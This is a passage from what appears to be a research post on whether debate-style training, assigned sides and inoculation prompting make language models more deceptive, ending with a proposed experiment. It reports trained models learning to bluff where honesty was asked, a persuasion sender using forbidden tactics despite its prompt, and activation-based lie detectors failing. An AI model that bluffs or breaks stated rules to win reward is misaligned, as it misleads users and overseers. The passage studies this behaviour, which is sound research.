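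Debate prompts also usually hide whether the assigned answer is wrong, as Khan and colleagues recommend, so the debater is never openly asked to argue for a falsehood. In prover-verifier games, the sneaky prover is explicitly told to write a wrong solution with a subtle flaw, so its prompt should inoculate better than a QuALITY debater's. The secrecy that makes for good debates may remove the part of the request that would protect the model elsewhere.

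Inoculation prompting also starts from fixed examples and changes only the instruction. An assignment rule affects the examples, and it creates many of the false arguments whose effects the instruction is meant to counteract. Even perfect inoculation would therefore only prevent harm that correct-only assignment doesn't cause.

Both teams used supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples, whereas most debate training rewards what the model itself writes. Tan and colleagues cite work by Azarbal and colleagues in which a similar method reduced cheating under reinforcement learning, so the effect may also hold there. However, in two of their settings, Wichers and colleagues saw signs that the protection weakens with more training steps, perhaps because training overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction. Training also overrode the critics' prompts in Kenton and colleagues' debate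 experiments.

Their "Honest Broker" critic may be the most worrying case, because it was asked for honesty but rewarded for attacks, which is the reverse of inoculation. It learned to bluff in a context that called for honesty, as most ordinary requests do. Wei and colleagues created a similar conflict when they listed forbidden tactics in the sender's prompt but rewarded only persuasion. The sender broke the rules even though they appeared in its private reasoning. Penalizing each forbidden tactic worked better and cut the number used by more than half.

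If the reasoning about inoculation holds, a debater forced to defend false answers half the time might be more honest in ordinary use than an agent that chooses its answers and learns to bluff on its own initiative. Nobody has tested this.

### An experiment that would isolate the rule

No published experiment seems to vary the assignment rule and then measure honesty, sycophancy or willingness to deceive on ordinary questions. Kenton and colleagues list the effects of debate training on deception, sycophancy and scheming as future work. Wei and colleagues measured dishonest tactics before and after training, but their sender had the same side throughout.

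A direct comparison would train three copies of one model on the same two-option questions, with the same judge and the same amount of training. One copy would defend an answer chosen by coin toss, one would always defend the correct answer, and one would choose which answer to defend. A fourth copy would train on something unrelated to persuasion as a control, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier training in honesty.

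These copies would differ both in what they write and in what their prompts ask for. To separate the two effects, researchers could save the coin-toss copy's speeches and train two fresh models on them, one with the original prompts and one with the sentence that names the assigned answer removed. If an assigned side works like an inoculation, the second model should mislead more on ordinary questions. If both mislead equally, the sentence gives no protection. Researchers could also train a third model with prompts that openly permit misleading arguments, to test whether a more explicit request protects better.

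Before and after training, each model would answer questions with no assigned side and no judge to win over. The researchers could count how often it contradicts what it says when asked neutrally, confirms a user's mistake or invents a source. They would need to check separately that the model still knows the right answer, to avoid mistaking lost knowledge for dishonesty. Detectors that read a model's internal activity may not help much. Wen and colleagues tried one that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own misleading model.

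The tests would have to be large because the effect could be small. Detecting a rise in misleading answers from 5% to 8%, with the usual 80% chance of success, would take about 1,050 independent questions per model. Each rule would also need several training runs, since a single run could turn out unusually honest or dishonest by luck.
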